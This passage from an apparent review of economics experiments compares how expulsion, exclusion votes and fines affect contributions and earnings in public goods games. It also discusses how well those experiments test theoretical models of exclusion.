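In a longer working paper, Cinyabuguma and colleagues compare their results with experiments on fines. Like Fehr and Gächter in 2000 and 2002, they found that people would pay to punish freeriders. They suggest that expulsion improved earnings more than fines did because it was a harsher penalty, because majority votes targeted freeriders more accurately, and because groups needed to punish fewer people. But they warn that the severity of expulsion depended on the numbers they chose, so it is unclear how far the result applies elsewhere.

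### Expulsion from a group of six

A group of 16 can spare a few members more easily than a small group can. *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good* (Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero, 2005) therefore tested expulsion in groups of six, with 96 students in Bonn. Each group played ten rounds with expulsion and ten without, and half the groups played with expulsion first. Members had 10 tokens per round, and each token a member contributed earned everyone in the group 0.6.

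Each member could cast one free vote per round, and three votes were enough to expel someone from a group of five or six. Expelled members still received their 10 tokens per round but took no further part in the game with expulsion.

The groups expelled 33 of the 96 students, and nearly half of those expulsions came in the first two rounds. After the first few rounds, the students who remained contributed more than 80 per cent of their tokens. If expelled members are counted as contributing nothing, the groups contributed about 70 per cent of what all six members could have. Contributions fell sharply in the games without expulsion.

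The evidence on earnings is weaker. The 2005 working paper describes the effect as "positive and significant", but its test on group averages, after allowing for expelled members, was significant only at the 7 per cent level. In the abstract of the published version, Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2010) call the effect positive but no longer describe it as significant. They also report that contributions were not significantly higher in the first and last rounds.

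Earnings are harder to raise in a small group because it has less to gain from expelling someone if its members already contribute fairly well. If one of six members has to leave and the other five contribute everything, the six earn 26.7 tokens each on average. They would earn as much without expelling anyone if they contributed 64 per cent of their tokens. In the groups of 16 at Brown, the corresponding figure for a single expulsion is 84 per cent.

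### Groups that vote for an exclusion rule

Dannenberg and colleagues had 460 students in Magdeburg play a public goods game in groups of five, in which each token contributed earned 0.4 for every member. The game had four phases of five rounds, and half of the groups voted before each phase on whether to have an exclusion rule. Under the rule, three of the five members could exclude someone until the next phase. Excluded members kept their tokens but got nothing from the pool.

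The rule was free for some groups, but in others it reduced everyone's tokens from 10 to 8 per round, whether or not the group excluded anybody. The table compares phases with and without the rule in the groups that could vote. The earnings include those of excluded members.

| | Contributions without the rule | Contributions with it | Earnings without the rule | Earnings with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
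| Free rule | 41% | 76% | 14.1 | 15.7 |
| Costly rule | 41% | 74% | 14.1 | 12.4 |

The free rule raised earnings slightly, but the costly rule lowered them despite a similar rise in contributions. With 8 tokens each, four members who contribute everything earn 12.8 per round. A group that paid for the rule and excluded even one person therefore could not earn as much as the average group without the rule.

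Excluding too many people also reduced the remaining members' earnings under the free rule. If two of the five were excluded, the other three could earn at most 12 tokens each. If only two members remained, each token contributed returned 0.8 tokens to the pair, so contributing made them poorer. About one in eight groups using the free rule shrank to two members.

Support for exclusion grew with experience. Under the free rule, it rose from 37 per cent of votes in the first phase to 80 per cent in the last. Under the costly rule, it rose from 16 to 49 per cent, although the rule reduced earnings. Dannenberg and colleagues take this as a sign that people value a fairer outcome as well as money.

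Cooperative groups might be more likely to choose the rule, so Dannenberg and colleagues had the other half of the groups follow the same sequences of phases without a vote. These groups contributed 73 per cent under the free rule and 71 per cent under the costly one, so the rule itself explains most of the difference.

The remaining members also contributed more than the best contributors did in groups without the rule, so removing low contributors does not fully explain the higher average.

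### Milder and shorter exclusion

Exclusion can raise contributions even when freeriders keep their share of the pool. In an experiment by Masclet (2003), which Maier-Rigaud and colleagues describe, each round began with a joint production task and ended with a social activity. One member's vote was enough to exclude another from that round's social activity. Contributions to the production task rose whether or not excluding someone had a cost.

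This design is similar to Sasaki and Uchida's model in that one person can exclude another. But excluders did not get a larger share of what the group had produced, because everyone had received their share before anyone was excluded.

The effect of exclusion seems to depend on what excluded people lose. According to Dannenberg and colleagues, Davis and Johnson found in 2015 that exclusion from an online chat had only a small effect on contributions. In the same year, Croson and others found very high cooperation under a rule that automatically excluded the lowest contributor from the benefit. An automatic rule also prevents people from leaving the work of excluding to others.

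Permanent exclusion deters freeriders more than a short suspension. In *Long- and Short-term Exclusion in the Public Goods Game*, Kittel and Neuhofer compared irreversible exclusion with suspension for one round and found that irreversible exclusion led to higher contributions and efficiency. Their explanation is that nobody wants to be the lowest contributor, so members keep trying to outdo each other until they all contribute everything, and that they have more to fear when exclusion lasts longer.

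Short exclusions may work better once the person returns, since Solda and Villeval found that a quicker return limited retaliation. Whether excluded people cooperated again and forgave the group also depended on the intentions they saw behind the punishment. In the Magdeburg experiment, members who came back after exclusion contributed closer to the average but still less than the others. Groups were also more likely to exclude them again, but not because of a bad reputation, since the screens did not identify anyone from one round to the next.

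### Why cooperation collapses at the end

Expelled members lose their future earnings, so the threat of expulsion stops working when the game is about to end. The next table compares what a member gains by freeriding for one round with what they lose in each later round if they are expelled, assuming that everyone else contributes everything.

| Experiment | Gain from freeriding once | Loss per later round after expulsion |
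|---|---|---|
| Brown, groups of 16 | 8 | 27 |
| Bonn, groups of six | 4 | 26 |
| Magdeburg, groups of five, free rule | 6 | 10 |

In all three experiments, if expulsion is certain, the loss of one later round is enough to make freeriding unprofitable. Expulsion can't deter freeriding in the last round, because there are no later rounds to miss. Contributions fell sharply in the last round at Brown and fell towards the end in Bonn. In Magdeburg, they dropped in the last round of each phase to about the level of groups without the rule.

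Unlike expulsion, fines can still deter freeriding in the last round, because members can impose them after the last contribution. In Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, contributions were higher in the last round than the average for the whole game. A group that will soon break up may therefore do better with fines, if some members are willing to pay to impose them without expecting anything back.

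If everyone expects contributions to collapse in round 15, the threat of expulsion should also fail in round 14. At Brown, a member who expected all the others to contribute nothing in round 15 would gain 8 tokens by freeriding in round 14 and lose only 5 through expulsion. Yet in the four groups that played with expulsion twice, contributions were still around 90 per cent or higher in round 14. A little optimism was enough to keep people contributing, because the threat works on a selfish member in round 14 if they expect the others to contribute more than 10 per cent of their tokens in round 15.

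Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model also predicts cooperation until the last round, but it assumes that voting to expel someone costs nothing. In the Brown experiment, a selfish member could never profit from voting to expel someone if all the others were known to be selfish too. The threat of expulsion worked there because some members were willing to carry it out anyway, or because others believed they were.

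Cinyabuguma and colleagues see the collapse as the "dark side" of expulsion, because members relied on the threat of it and did not learn to trust each other. In experiments where people could talk to each other, contributions fell much less at the end. Even after the collapse, the students who played with expulsion twice returned to high contributions as soon as the second game began, and contributed more than in the first.

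### One vote to expel and one to fine

Few experiments have let groups use both expulsion and punishment. In Lowen and Schmitt's (2013) *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, groups played 15 rounds, and members could vote to expel others only once, after round 5. In one version, they could also vote after round 10 on whether to punish those who remained. Lowen and Schmitt chose this design because real groups seldom get the chance to expel someone, while lesser punishments are common.

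Members contributed more before the punishment vote if they knew it was coming, but the group's overall efficiency barely changed. In their 2011 working paper, Lowen and Schmitt report efficiency of 58.07 per cent with expulsion alone and 57.13 per cent with both expulsion and punishment, after the costs of voting and punishing.

These costs, or lower contributions after the vote, must have used up the extra earnings. Fines alone also raise contributions without necessarily raising earnings.

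The people expelled from groups that could punish after round 10 had contributed more than those expelled from the other groups. Lowen and Schmitt describe this as a higher standard for staying in the group. Alternatively, groups may have expelled their lowest contributors in both versions, and even the lowest contributors may have given more when they expected a second vote.

Lowen and Schmitt conclude that the threat of expulsion may not help unless groups can expel members in every round. This is plausible because someone who plans to freeride can contribute for five rounds, survive the vote and then freeride for ten rounds with no risk of expulsion. At Brown, members faced another vote after every round but the last, and those who stayed contributed nearly everything.

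Both versions of the game included the expulsion vote, so comparing them shows what a later punishment adds to expulsion, but not whether expulsion or punishment would work better alone. Players also had only one chance to use each sanction, and different numbers of rounds remained after each.

### Fining the unlucky and excluding the unwilling

Psychologists at Indiana University let people choose between fining and excluding each freerider. They wanted to know how people treat someone who contributes little by accident. Each participant played with four computer-controlled players, although the instructions said the others might be people or computers.

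Everyone decided how many of their 10 points to contribute, and the computer then randomly added or subtracted between 2 and 4 points. Participants saw each player's intended and actual contributions. They could then fine the player, paying a quarter of a point for each point deducted, or exclude the player for free. A new player replaced each excluded player.

When 351 students could both fine and exclude others, fines depended more on what a person actually contributed, and exclusion depended more on what the person had meant to contribute. Someone who meant to contribute 7 points but ended up contributing 3 was therefore more likely to be fined than their intention alone would suggest, but less likely to be excluded than their actual contribution alone would suggest. This difference did not appear in the first round but developed as people gained experience.

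The psychologists suggest that people do not want to lose a well-meaning partner over an accident. Deciding whether to keep someone also means predicting what they will do next, and an intended contribution is a better guide to that than an accidental one.

In another experiment with 258 students, two of the computer players responded to fines and two did not. The responsive players started near 8 points and raised their intended contribution by 2 points each round if someone fined them, or lowered it by 2 if no one did. The unresponsive players stayed at about 3 points whatever happened.

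A fine could therefore earn the participant more than it cost, unlike in Sasaki and Uchida's model. It changed a responsive player's next contribution by 4 points. Since the pool grew by a factor of 1.6 and five players shared it, this was worth about 1.3 points to the participant, while a one-point fine cost 0.25. But the computer players often imposed fines too, so the participant's own fine was not always necessary.

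Participants tended to exclude unresponsive players and to fine responsive ones. For example, participants were about 25 percentage points less likely to exclude a player who meant to contribute 1 point, actually contributed 2 and earned 8 points more than they did if that player was responsive. Participants who did not exclude this player were about 17 percentage points more likely to fine them if they were responsive. There was clear evidence of a difference in exclusion for only 26 per cent of the combinations of contributions and earnings, and of a difference in fines for only 15 per cent.

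The participants in Indiana considered how each person had reacted to earlier fines, whereas the switching players in the 2018 model by Liu and colleagues consider only the number of defectors. A group that considers these reactions can use fines to correct people who respond to them and exclude only those who do not.

People also adapted their use of exclusion to what others did. When the computer players based their sanctions on actual contributions, participants gave actual contributions more weight in deciding whom to exclude, but their fines hardly changed. In another version, the computer replaced half of all contributions with a random number, and participants still fined people for bad results they could not have prevented.

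We cannot conclude from the Indiana experiments whether excluding or fining freeriders is better for a group, because the computer players followed fixed rules and excluding someone was free while fining was not. A newcomer also replaced each excluded player, so people who excluded someone could hope for a better partner but not a larger share.

Mistakes cost more with permanent expulsion than with fines. With the payoffs used in Bonn, each remaining member loses 6 tokens per round if the group expels someone who would have contributed all 10 tokens in every later round. A mistaken fine causes a loss only once, unless it also makes the person less willing to contribute.

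Majority votes give high contributors some protection from being expelled by mistake. In the experiment at Brown, people could expel a high contributor only with support from half the group, whereas in Zurich a single person could fine one without anyone else's agreement.

### How far the experiments test the models

In the experiments at Brown, in Bonn and in Magdeburg, group members enjoyed the good jointly, so expelling someone never gave the others a larger share. A person left alone would have received only 0.2 to 0.6 tokens for each one contributed. These experiments therefore leave out the gain that lets exclusion spread from a single excluder in Sasaki and Uchida's model. Expulsion raised earnings anyway, so it can also help a group in a way their model does not include, by frightening people into contributing.

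Majority voting is another difference between the experiments and the model. A lone excluder in the model can remove all four freeriders, but the first member at Brown who wanted to expel someone needed seven others to agree. A successful vote there cost only a quarter of a token, or 2.5 per cent of a full contribution, and votes in Bonn and Magdeburg were free. Members therefore had little reason to leave the voting to others, so the experiments provide little evidence on whether second-order freeriders would undermine exclusion if it cost more.

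The models are used to work out how many sanctioners a population needs, but in the experiments everyone could sanction. At Brown, 22 per cent of students cast no votes during a game, and expulsion still worked. So a group does not need everyone to take part, but this result does not show how few would be enough. To find the minimum, researchers would have to vary the number of people who can or will sanction.

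In the model, established excluders can keep defectors out even if exclusion rarely succeeds. But in the experiments in *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*, Sousa (2010) found that fines did not promote cooperation if they were unlikely to take effect and freeriders often went unpunished. He concludes that people have to see punishment in use before they fear it.

Expulsion was also rare in the Brown experiment. But members cast the most votes in the first round, when they usually expelled at least one person, and they could see how many votes each person had received. Freeriders therefore had good reason to take the threat seriously, even though groups seldom needed to expel anyone later.

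To test the models directly, researchers could divide the pool among the members who remain and let a single member exclude others at a fixed cost per exclusion. In the running example, a lone excluder should make a profit if each exclusion costs 0.4 and a loss if each costs 0.8. Researchers could use computer players as the freeriders, so that fear of exclusion does not change their behaviour, and form new groups every round. They could also vary the number of excluders and repeat the sessions with fines, to measure the share of sanctioners in the population at which each sanction becomes profitable.
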